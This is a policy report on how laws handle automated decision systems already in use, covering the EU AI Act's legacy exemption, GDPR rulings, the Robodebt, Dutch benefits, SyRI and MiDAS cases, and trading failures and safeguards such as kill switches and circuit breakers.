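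The legislators could have set a compliance deadline for every system already in use. Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act beyond high-level overviews* calls the exemption a loophole and contrasts it with ordinary product-safety law, which usually sets a later date after which non-compliant products must leave the market. The Act sets such dates for public authorities and for general-purpose models. Thousands of businesses have built products on those models, yet the legislators gave the models' developers two years to comply instead of an indefinite exemption. Dependence on a system can justify a long transition, but it doesn't explain why private lenders should never have to comply.

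Postponing the duties also exempted more systems. A hiring system launched in early 2027 would have had to comply under the original timetable. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, told Soares that such a system "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely" unless someone substantially alters it.

### The incentive to leave a system alone

Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, told Soares that the timetable encourages companies to release their riskiest systems before the duties begin, because the most obligations apply to those systems. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory also expected companies to rush systems to market. This is still a prediction, because the cut-off for systems in the eight areas is a year away.

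The incentive after the cut-off may do more harm, because it can discourage vendors from fixing exempt systems. Suppose it would cost a vendor €500,000 to bring an exempt credit-scoring system into compliance. The vendor discovers that the model underrates recent immigrants. Correcting this would cost €60,000 and bring in €200,000 in new business. If every older system had to comply by a fixed date, the vendor would have to spend the €500,000 anyway, so the correction would be worth making. Under the exemption, a correction that counts as a significant change also triggers the compliance cost, for a total of €560,000. The vendor then does better by leaving the model as it is, even though the rule was meant to make such systems fairer.

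Lawyers already advise clients on how to stay exempt. In *Special regime for high-risk AI legacy systems*, written before the postponement passed, the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte recommends that companies record a system's design before the cut-off, including its training methods and decision thresholds. After the cut-off, they should review even minor changes in case one ends the exemption. The advice is legally sensible, and good record-keeping is useful in itself, but a company that follows it will weigh every improvement against the risk of coming under the Act.

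Other pressures encourage companies to replace older systems or make them compliant. Credit models become less accurate as the economy and borrowers change, so lenders have their own reason to replace them. A vendor that also sells to public authorities must have a compliant version by 2030, and may find it cheaper to sell that version to everyone. Large banks may require compliance in their contracts. Exempt systems must also still comply with discrimination and data protection law.

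The exemption will probably last longer for some kinds of AI than for others. Companies that build on language models change them every few months and may lose the exemption quickly. A statistical credit score can stay in use much longer. If a European score lasted as long as the old FICO scores did in American mortgage lending, it could remain exempt from the high-risk duties into the 2040s.

### What counts as a significant change

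The Act does not define a "significant change" in a system's design, but its preamble equates the term with "substantial modification", which the Act does define. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first conformity assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider had it assessed. SRD Rechtsanwälte argue that the two tests differ, because the exemption depends specifically on the original design. The preamble guides judges but does not bind them, so a court may have to decide whether the tests are the same.

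The definition is also hard to apply to systems sold before the duties began. It compares a changed system with its first conformity assessment, which these systems may never have had. The company's own design record may be the only evidence of what the system was like before the change, and whoever writes that record can influence how large later changes appear.

Schnurr's paper, from a research series supported by companies including Apple and Microsoft, shows how hard it is to draw the line even with an assessment to compare against. A retailer buys a high-risk system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. If the retailer starts using it to judge existing employees for promotion as well, feeds in their attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings, it has probably made a substantial modification. Schnurr then considers smaller changes:

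- The retailer uses the system for every job it advertises.
- It retrains the model on the past year's applications, which slightly shifts the results for different groups of people.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the language model inside the system with a newer one, and accuracy changes considerably.

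Any of these might alter who gets an interview, but changes that the provider described and assessed in advance do not count as substantial. Schnurr points out that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to write the first assessment. A broad one lets a company correct its model without repeating the whole process, which is good for safety, but it could also let the model drift far from the version that was assessed.

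The retailer's third change matters for older systems because moving a threshold can reduce bias without changing the model, as British police found with face matching. If European authorities decide that moving a threshold changes a system's design, companies will hesitate to make one of the cheapest corrections. If they decide it doesn't, a company could make an exempt system much harsher without coming under the Act. The authorities could avoid both results by judging a change by its effects on people, in line with Schnurr's proposal that guidelines consider whether a change creates new or greater risks.

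A system can also behave differently when nobody has changed it. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses a model to estimate each patient's surgical risk. A second vendor's system monitors patients after their operations and uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm. The first vendor updates its model, as planned in advance, and the estimates improve for elderly patients. The scores now have a different meaning, so the second system may miss patients it would previously have caught, although neither vendor has made a substantial modification.

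The definition is even harder to apply to AI agents. A company might license a general-purpose assistant for office work, and the vendor might later enable it to plan and use other software. The assistant could then begin sorting job applications, a high-risk use, even though no one deployed it for that purpose. Schnurr thinks the Act's rules on changes of purpose fit such systems badly because they were written on the assumption that a person chooses the purpose. The Commission is preparing guidelines on substantial modification, and until it publishes them, companies have to judge for themselves.

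### Data protection law already binds running systems

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers old and new systems alike. It became law in 2016 and applied from May 2018. Under its preamble, organisations had those two years to bring their existing uses of personal data into line.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards. Unlike the AI Act's high-risk rules, Article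 22 covers hand-coded rules as well as machine learning.

For years the word "solely" gave companies an easy defence. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, scores people on how likely they are to repay. A person who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain the score and delete incorrect data. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The lender could not explain the score because it had not calculated it.

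In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with low scores. The judges reasoned that under any other reading, neither the scoring company nor the lender would owe the applicant the protections of Article 22.

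The ruling applied to a scoring system that German lenders had depended on for decades. SCHUFA could keep producing the score if one of the exceptions applied and people had the required safeguards, or if lenders gave the score less weight. Finding out how much weight a lender gives the score may require examining many refusals. In a later case, decided in February 2025, the Court held that people can demand a meaningful explanation of how a company used their data to reach an automated decision. In that case, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or regulator must weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

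Drivers have used Article 22 against Uber. In April 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam found that the company had used automated decisions to dismiss several drivers for alleged fraud, and that its staff had little more than a symbolic role. The Dutch data protection authority supervises Uber because its European headquarters are in Amsterdam. The authority fined Uber €290 million in 2024 for sending drivers' data to the United States without adequate protection, and it fined the company €825 million in August 2026. Companies can challenge such fines before the regulator and then in court, which can take years.

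The GDPR shows that legislators can apply new duties to systems an entire industry relies on without stopping lending. But more than five years passed between Article 22 taking effect and the SCHUFA ruling, and in that time credit bureaus could plausibly argue that it did not apply to them. Article 22 also protects individuals only one decision at a time. It does not require companies to test their models for bias before using them, as the AI Act will for new high-risk systems. If a credit-scoring system is exempt from the AI Act, people will still be able to challenge the scores it gives them, but the duties meant to prevent bad scores will not apply.

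### American agencies and Colorado

The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, applied to AI systems that federal agencies were already using. For every high-impact use, an agency had until April 2026 to test the system under realistic conditions, assess its likely effects and arrange continuing monitoring. It also had to train the staff who operate the system, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. An agency that could not meet these requirements by the deadline had to stop using the system.

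The memorandum lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a requirement for a particular system after deciding in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would seriously impede critical operations. The officer must review the waiver every year and report it to the budget office, and the agency must publish a summary. Small pilots can also be exempt. Unlike the European exemption, a waiver requires the officer to justify exempting a particular system and to reconsider that decision.

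The agencies largely police themselves. They could end their duty to comply for a system by removing its high-impact label, as several did around the deadline. Their public lists also have so many gaps that outsiders cannot easily tell how many systems met the requirements and how many continued under waivers. The Biden administration had told agencies to bring their systems into compliance or stop using them by December 2024, with extensions of up to a year. The new memorandum replaced that instruction and moved the deadline to April 2026. A later administration could withdraw the memorandum just as easily, and people harmed by an agency's system cannot sue under it.

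In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad American state law on AI in important decisions, including those about lending, housing, employment and government services. It would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and most users to assess each system every year, however old it was. Legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026. In May 2026, before the law had taken effect, they replaced it with a narrower one that begins on 1 January 2027.

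The new law also applies to systems already in use, because its duties arise when an organisation uses automated technology to help make an important decision. But it drops the general duty of care and the yearly assessments. Organisations must instead tell people that they use such technology, explain unfavourable decisions, and let people correct their data and ask for human review. A Colorado lender that has used the same scoring model since 2015 will have to explain its refusals but will not have to check every year whether the model discriminates.

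## What happened when harmful benefit systems were challenged

A law that covers systems already in use still needs somebody to enforce it, often against an agency that wants to keep using the system. Four benefit systems show how long enforcement can take: Australia's Robodebt, the rules and risk model behind the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a separate Dutch profiling system called SyRI, and MiDAS in the US state of Michigan. Courts or governments stopped the harmful practice in all four cases, but in three they did so years after the first clear warning.

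### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used a fixed formula to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office only had the total an employer had paid over a longer period, often a year. The software divided that total evenly among the fortnights, a step known as income averaging, and compared the average with what the person had reported at the time. If the average was higher, the benefits agency asked the person to explain the difference, which could mean finding payslips from as far back as 2010. If the person did not provide enough information, the agency treated the average as their real income and demanded repayment.

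Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. The tax office records A$26,000 for the year. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person appears to have concealed A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits.

The size of the false debt depends on how quickly benefits fall as income rises. Suppose the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 60 cents for every dollar a recipient earns above A$150. An averaged income of A$1,000 a fortnight would reduce the benefit by 0.6 × 850, or A$510. Over 13 fortnights, the agency would demand A$6,630 from someone who had received exactly what the law allowed. Averaging also understates the person's income during the months of work, but this does not cancel the error, because the person was not claiming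 benefits then.

The formula was reliable only for people whose pay barely changed. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), a Federal Court of Australia judge wrote that senior officials and the responsible minister should have seen the problem, since many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. Prime Minister Albanese's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* put the number of victims higher, at more than 500,000.

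The first warning about Robodebt came before the scheme began. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) quotes the account given by the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme. In late 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that the law required officials to use a person's actual fortnightly income. In February 2015, officials told two ministers that, according to the department's advice, the plan would need new legislation. By early March, the proposal for the cabinet said that no new legislation was needed and did not mention income averaging. The cabinet approved a package of measures that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt.

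The problem was public knowledge by early 2017. Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy, warned about income averaging that year. In ANU Reporter's *income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, he recalled thinking that the agency "can't possibly have done that". The Royal Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme in early 2017.

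Some people appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal and won. The tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt, but each decision settled only one person's case. An appeal by the department could have led to a court ruling that covered everybody, but the department did not appeal these decisions and went on using the formula. An agency can keep an unlawful system running for a long time by giving in to the few people who complain.

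Deanna Amato, with help from Victoria Legal Aid, brought the test case that ended income averaging. On 19 November 2019, while her case was before the Federal Court, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts from averaged income alone. Eight days later it agreed to court orders declaring that such an average could not prove a debt.

The government then cancelled the debts and refunded the money. In 2021 it settled a class action for a further A$112 million, or just under A$300 for each person who had repaid something, before legal costs. The judge who approved that settlement saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission, which sat from 2022 to 2023, published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen, and two claimants used them to seek permission to reopen the case. In June 2026 the Federal Court of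 Australia approved a new settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including up to A$475 million in compensation. Many claimants can choose between a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 and an individual assessment. The last payments should arrive by the end of July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays part of parents' childcare costs and expects them to pay the rest. For years it applied an all-or-nothing rule. A parent who had received €10,000 but could not prove paying the last €200 of their own share might have to repay all of it. The authority judged, often on thin evidence, that many parents had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and then refused them payment plans. Some lost their homes or jobs.

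From 2013 the tax authority also used a model, trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications, to score applications for the risk of error. Staff checked the ones with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority later found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

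The model caused only part of the scandal. Many of the affected parents came under suspicion because officials had investigated their childminding agency and stopped payments to all its customers. The harshest measure, the demand for full repayment, came from a fixed rule that officials had derived from the law and judges had upheld. A fairer model would have changed which parents the authority checked, but not what happened to those who had made a small mistake.

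In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote in an internal memo that the authority had treated parents at one agency wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on it. That August the National Ombudsman published a critical report on the same case, involving more than 200 families. A lawyer for the parents, two members of parliament and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws kept pressing for answers. In October 2019 the country's highest administrative court reversed its position and ruled that the law did not require all-or-nothing repayment. The authority stopped using the risk model in 2020.

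A parliamentary committee's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020), blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the administrative courts. The government resigned in January 2021. It had already promised at least €30,000 to each wronged parent, with more for those who could show greater losses. The authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Assessing their individual losses has taken years, and the delay has drawn further complaints.

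### SyRI

The Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment was responsible for SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie*, which people often confuse with the separate childcare scandal. A law that took effect in 2014 let public bodies combine their records on work, taxes, housing, debts, benefits and other matters. In practice they did this for residents of selected, mostly poor neighbourhoods. Software replaced names with codes and compared the records with risk indicators. Inspectors then reviewed the matches and reported the people they thought worth investigating.

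The government said that SyRI used fixed indicators and did not learn from data. But it refused to disclose the indicators or the model, so the judges could not check this.

The data protection authority criticised the plan in early 2014, before SyRI was in use. A coalition of civil rights groups and two writers sued in 2018, and the country's largest trade union joined them. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, because it was not transparent or verifiable enough to justify such a large intrusion. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended.

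Nobody has published a count of the people SyRI harmed, and no compensation scheme followed. The court found that processing so much private information without adequate safeguards was enough to make the system unlawful, so it did not need proof that SyRI had wrongly accused anyone. This made SyRI easier to challenge than a system whose victims must each prove a loss. But the court did not forbid similar analysis under a better law. In 2024 the Dutch parliament approved a law, which critics call "Super SyRI", that lets other groups of organisations pool and analyse data about suspected fraud and organised crime.

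### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. MiDAS used fixed rules to compare what claimants and employers had reported, and treated differences as possible fraud. It also averaged earnings, as Robodebt later did. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then claimed benefits for the other eight, would appear to have earned $500 in each of those eight weeks.

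MiDAS sent claimants a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked. If no reply arrived within ten days, the system could issue a finding of fraud without any official looking at the case. The state then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times their value, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

Claimants and a trade union sued in federal court in April 2015, and by September Michigan's unemployment agency had stopped issuing fully automatic findings of fraud. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) attributes the change to the lawsuit and to pressure from the federal government, which pays states to run unemployment insurance and sets conditions for the money. In 2017 the state legislature passed a law requiring people to make these decisions.

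The agency later reviewed 22,427 fully automatic findings and concluded that 93% were wrong. It also reviewed 31,206 findings in which staff had played some part and concluded that 44% were wrong. Most estimates put the number of people falsely accused at around 40,000. The state refunded about $21 million. Claimants had to litigate until 2022 before the state's Supreme Court ruled that they could sue for damages for the harm itself. They then settled for $20 million, and a judge approved the settlement in 2024, more than eight years after the automatic findings stopped.

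### How long it took to stop them

| System | Type of software | Start | First clear warning | End of the harmful practice | Delay after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Fixed formula | July 2015 | Late 2014, from government lawyers | November 2019 | About 5 years |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Learned model to select cases, alongside a fixed repayment rule | 2013 for the model; earlier for the rule | March 2017, from an internal legal adviser | October 2019 for the rule; 2020 for the model | More than 2½ years for the rule; about 3 years for the model |
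| SyRI | Said to be fixed indicators; never disclosed | 2014 | Early 2014, from the data protection authority | February 2020 | About 6 years |
| MiDAS | Fixed rules | October 2013 | April 2015, from a federal lawsuit | By September 2015 | About 5 months |

Michigan's delay may look short partly because nobody has searched its files as thoroughly as the other governments'. The Australian Royal Commission could compel the government to produce its internal legal advice, and the Dutch memo came to light during the parliamentary investigation. The delay for MiDAS is counted from a public lawsuit, and people inside the agency may have raised concerns before then. But unlike the other governments, Michigan also faced an outside authority that paid for the programme and could attach conditions.

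None of these agencies had to stop paying benefits when it lost the system. Australia ended averaging simply by announcing it, and Michigan kept MiDAS for ordinary claims but returned fraud decisions to its staff. These cases are therefore poor evidence that the agencies could not function without the software. The Australian government depended mainly on the savings it had promised, and ending the scheme also meant admitting that it had acted unlawfully. Both can delay a correction as much as a technical obstacle can, but they require different remedies. Australia could already switch Robodebt off, so making that technically easier would not have helped.

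The cases also suggest that simple software can be hard to correct even when people understand it. Anyone could follow Robodebt's arithmetic, and Whiteford found the flaw from outside the government. Discrimination was harder to see in the Dutch learned model, but the Australian government took longer to give up its simple formula after its own lawyers had questioned it.

### What happened in less famous cases

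These four cases are famous because the harm was great. Redden and her colleagues at Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab worked with the charity Carnegie UK to find a wider range of cases. In 2020 they asked experts for examples and searched press reports and official documents for automated decision systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. They found 61 and studied 12 in more depth, interviewing 23 people.

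Only 31 of the 61 cases were systems that an authority had removed after putting them into use. Another nine ended after a trial and three during development. The remaining 18 were bans or pauses imposed in advance, mostly on facial recognition, in places where the police may never have used it. Policing and the courts accounted for 32 of the 61 cases, and welfare and benefit fraud for 12.

Redden and colleagues also recorded why authorities stopped, sometimes listing several reasons for one system. In 31 cases, officials doubted that the system worked. Civil society groups had criticised or protested against 26 systems, journalists had investigated 24, and legal action had helped end 19. Of the 31 systems already in use, 18 ended after a government review or a legal challenge. Officials dropped many systems because of poor performance, which suggests that agencies sometimes correct themselves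 and is good news for reformers. But once a system was running, an outside body usually helped end it.

Some contracts were expensive for governments to leave. Indiana hired IBM to automate its welfare administration, and thousands of people wrongly lost food stamps, health cover and other benefits. IBM still expected the state to honour the contract, and the two sides fought a long and costly court case over it.

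*The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) improves on a list of cancellations by including systems that survived. Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues searched three databases of AI incidents and other sources for campaigns to end a harmful algorithm, then chose 40 with enough public evidence to construct a timeline. The owners had abandoned 24 of the systems, and the other 16 were still in use. The systems ranged from hand-coded rules to machine learning and chatbots, and included both corporate and government systems.

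The researchers found six phases, although not every case had all of them and campaigners often had to repeat some. People discover that a system exists or does harm, gather evidence about it, and publicize the problem. The system's owner then responds to the campaigners and decides whether to repair or abandon it. The last phase is what happens afterwards to the software and the people it affected.

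The first phase can take years if nobody knows the system exists, but change can come quickly once the public finds out. Oregon's human services department had spent four years on a pilot that predicted child maltreatment. It decided to stop two weeks after the Associated Press published an investigation. Missouri announced its plan to allocate home care with an algorithm before using it. Legal aid groups, researchers and nurses worked out how the algorithm would affect 1,200 patients, and the state abandoned it before it could do any harm. This fits Collingridge's advice to find mistakes while they are still easy to fix.

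Every system that a court or regulator ended under existing law took much longer to stop than the rest, often several years. In Idaho, lawyers for people with disabilities spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to overturn an algorithm that had cut their clients' care. New laws that banned a specific use worked faster, according to Johnson and colleagues, but a legislature has to agree on one first.

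Their study also provides some direct evidence of entrenchment. A standalone chatbot was much easier to abandon than software built into an agency's work. The US National Eating Disorders Association dropped its chatbot, Tessa, soon after users posted its harmful advice. Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received, and some lost so many hours that their daily lives changed drastically. When a court struck the algorithm down, three years after the state introduced it, officials had to scramble to create another way to assess people. An agency that keeps some trained assessors, and budgets for a return to the old method, can obey such a ruling sooner.

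Most owners did not reopen the decisions their systems had made, and most paid no compensation. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people who had sued, but nothing to hundreds of others whose care it had cut in the same way. The algorithm's developer paid nothing and could keep selling it elsewhere. The victims of Robodebt fared better by comparison, although they had to wait.

### Why nobody knows how many harmful systems survive

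In Johnson and colleagues' study, 60% of the systems had ended, but that doesn't mean 60% of all harmful systems end. Suppose governments run 1,000 harmful systems, critics discover 50 and campaign against them, and the campaigns end 30. A study of the campaigns would find that 60% of the systems ended, while a study of cancellations would include only the 30 successes. The true figure would be 3% if the other 950 systems were still running and 53% if agencies had quietly dropped 500 of them for their own reasons, but both studies would have the same results in either case.

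How researchers find and count cases adds to the problem. Johnson and colleagues chose well-documented systems, which are more likely to have attracted reporters and lawyers. They also counted a product as abandoned if one customer had stopped using it, even if others had not. Redden and colleagues found ten legal challenges, of which eight had succeeded. But when a claimant sues and loses, the system usually keeps running, so it never appears on a list of cancelled systems. The eight victories are therefore weak evidence of a new claimant's chances.

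Some harmful systems survive a campaign against them. Jordan uses an algorithm called Takaful to decide which poor households receive cash, and has refused to publish the full list of poverty measures the algorithm uses. Takaful was still in use, despite the criticism, when Johnson and colleagues finished their study.

To measure how often harmful systems survive, researchers would need a complete list of the systems in use on a given date. They would have to test a random sample for harm, including systems that nobody had complained about, and check several years later which ones the agencies had changed or removed. Public registers are still too incomplete for this. The cases in both studies also date from before AI agents were in common use, so the findings cannot show whether agencies will find AI agents harder to give up.

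### Australia after Robodebt

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Australia consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in government services. Under it, agencies would explain in plain language where they use automation, give people a clear way to seek a review, and publish their rules and algorithms so independent experts could examine them. The commission also proposed a body to monitor and audit these systems. Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, says the government accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle, in November 2023.

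Progress has been slow. The government held a consultation on a framework in late 2024. In July 2026, three years after the Royal Commission's report, it announced that it would regulate automated decisions by federal agencies, with the Attorney-General in charge (iTnews, *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*). In September Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill. According to the summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), agencies would have to assess risks, explain automated decisions to the people affected and keep a human accountable. With some exceptions, they could not automate decisions that call for discretion.

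Chaney's bill would also prohibit unlawful automation, but Robodebt was unlawful from the start. Australia lacked somebody outside the department who could inspect the method early and order the department to stop using it. The Royal Commission proposed a body with the power to monitor and audit, but not to order a system stopped. An auditor's public report might have embarrassed the government into acting sooner, but ministers knew about serious criticism by early 2017 and continued the scheme for more than two and a half years.

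A more recent case shows why existing systems need checking whenever the law changes. In 2022 Australia's Parliament required officials to consider a jobseeker's circumstances before cancelling their payments for failing to meet certain conditions. Nobody made sure that the software was updated to match, and it went on cancelling payments automatically. In 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that 964 people had lost their payments this way between April 2022 and July 2024.

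### The American drive against fraud

Meanwhile, the United States is expanding its use of technology against fraud. In March 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to share more data with each other to find fraud and waste. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which oversees public health insurance for older, disabled and poor Americans, began an experiment in six states in which companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare should pay for certain treatments. The companies earn a share of the money they save. Any decision to refuse payment must be made by a clinician, but the company that employs the clinician still gains from the refusal.

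That October, CMS said it hoped to quadruple its suspensions of healthcare providers within six months (Robles, 2026, *CMS hopes to quadruple provider suspensions over next six months, official says*). It had also gained a new power to exclude providers. These measures target clinics and medical equipment suppliers rather than patients. Fraud by such businesses is a real and expensive problem, and they can defend themselves better than the households that received Robodebt letters.

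Still, a target for suspensions can encourage the mistakes that savings targets encouraged in Australia. Federal rules let CMS suspend payments on a credible allegation of fraud, before anyone has proved it. Suppose the agency suspends 100 providers and is wrong about 10. To reach 400, it may have to act on weaker evidence. If it is wrong about 20% of the additional 300, it will have suspended 70 honest providers instead of 10. A large hospital group can survive months without Medicare payments while it contests the allegation, but a small rural clinic may have to close, leaving its patients to find care elsewhere.

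## Whether safeguards can keep pace with automated markets

The Australian government took about five years to stop Robodebt after its lawyers' first warning. A faulty trading program can ruin its owner in under an hour and move prices across a whole market in minutes. Courts and legislatures cannot respond in that time, so the only safeguards that help are those already built into the trading systems. Most of the evidence on how well these safeguards work concerns programs that follow fixed rules, which have traded for decades and failed publicly several times. The evidence on trading programs that learn, and on AI agents, comes almost entirely from simulations.

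### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of 30 large American companies fell almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, below the previous day's close. It lost about 600 of those points in five minutes and regained most of the 600 within about twenty minutes. The two American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the day in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

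Investors were already nervous about Greek debt. At 2:32 pm a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. The company's trading algorithm followed one fixed rule, which was to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price.

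Under this rule, high trading volume counted as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. Fast trading firms bought many of the contracts, then tried to sell them and ended up trading them among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. If the market trades 50,000 contracts in a minute, the algorithm sells 4,500 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts around until volume reaches 100,000, the algorithm sells 9,000, although no new buyer has appeared. The company sold the first 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. In an earlier, similar sale, when it used traders as well as algorithms that considered price and time, the first 75,000 took more than five hours.

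By 2:45 pm, the standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk to $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level. At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading in the contract for five seconds because the waiting orders would have pushed the price down too far at once. New buyers arrived during the pause. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose, even though the mutual fund company's algorithm kept selling until about 2:51.

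The timing suggests that the pause helped, but a single episode cannot prove it, since low prices might have attracted buyers anyway. Unlike most forms of regulation, the pause had the advantage of not requiring anyone to know what caused the crash. The regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year, but people still dispute how much he contributed to the crash.

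The recovery in futures did not immediately reach individual shares. Many trading firms had set their programs to stop when prices moved unusually far, so that staff could check for errors. Stopping was prudent for each firm, but with so many stopped at once, most of the buyers were gone. Some shares then sold at "stub quotes", absurd prices that dealers posted only because the rules required them to quote something, and shares in the consulting firm Accenture briefly sold for a cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from the shares' prices minutes earlier.

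The United States already had a market-wide circuit breaker, a rule that pauses all share trading after a large fall. It required the Dow to fall at least 10%, and after 2:30 pm even a 10% fall would not have triggered it. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares, but orders moved to other exchanges that had not slowed.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of American shares when it nearly destroyed itself on 1 August 2012. The SEC's 2013 order against the company describes what happened. Knight had written new code for a programme that the New York Stock Exchange was launching that morning. A technician installed the code on only seven of the eight servers that sent out Knight's orders. The eighth still held an old function, unused since 2003, and the new software reused the signal that had once activated it.

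The old function was supposed to stop sending orders once it had filled a customer's request, but Knight had moved the code that kept count and had never retested the function. While handling 212 customer orders, the server sent millions of its own. In 45 minutes Knight made four million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. The company lost more than $460 million.

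Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the company did not treat such messages as alerts. When engineers tried to repair the fault, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those too. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop the orders.

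An SEC rule in force since 2011 already required brokers to have automatic controls on the orders they send to exchanges. Knight had such controls at earlier stages but not at the last one, where the fault occurred. These were the right kind of safeguard, but nobody outside the company had checked that they covered every route to the market. More than a year after the fault, when a rival had already taken Knight over, the SEC fined it $12 million.

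### Four controls and their limits

Regulators and exchanges strengthened the controls after both events. These controls apply at different levels, from a single firm's orders to all share trading in the country.

| Control | Who applies it | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade risk limit | The trading firm or its broker | Rejects an order that is too large or too far from the current price | Does not see how many other firms are selling |
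| Kill switch | The trading firm, its broker or the exchange | Cancels a system's waiting orders and blocks new ones | Cannot undo completed trades |
| Price band | All exchanges that trade a share | Prevents trades outside a range around the recent price | Can separate the prices of related investments |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | All exchanges together | Pauses or ends trading after a large fall in an index | Does not bring in new buyers or money |

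American price bands limit how far a share's price can move from its recent average. During most of the trading day, if a large company's shares have averaged $100 over the past five minutes, nobody can trade them below $95 or above $105. If the lowest offer to sell stays at $95 for 15 seconds, every exchange pauses trading in the share for five minutes and then restarts it with an auction. The range moves with the average, so a share can still fall a long way, but not in a few seconds.

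The market-wide rule now uses the S&P 500. If the index falls 7% or 13% from the previous day's close, all share trading pauses for 15 minutes, unless it is nearly the end of the day. If it falls 20%, trading ends until the next day.

Since 2018, European rules have required exchanges and firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch, which cancels all of a firm's waiting orders at once. The EU's AI Act doesn't list trading as high-risk, but these older rules apply whether or not a program uses AI. A kill switch would have saved Knight a great deal of money if someone had used it in the first minute. After 45 minutes, it would have stopped the trading but left Knight with billions of dollars of shares to sell or buy back.

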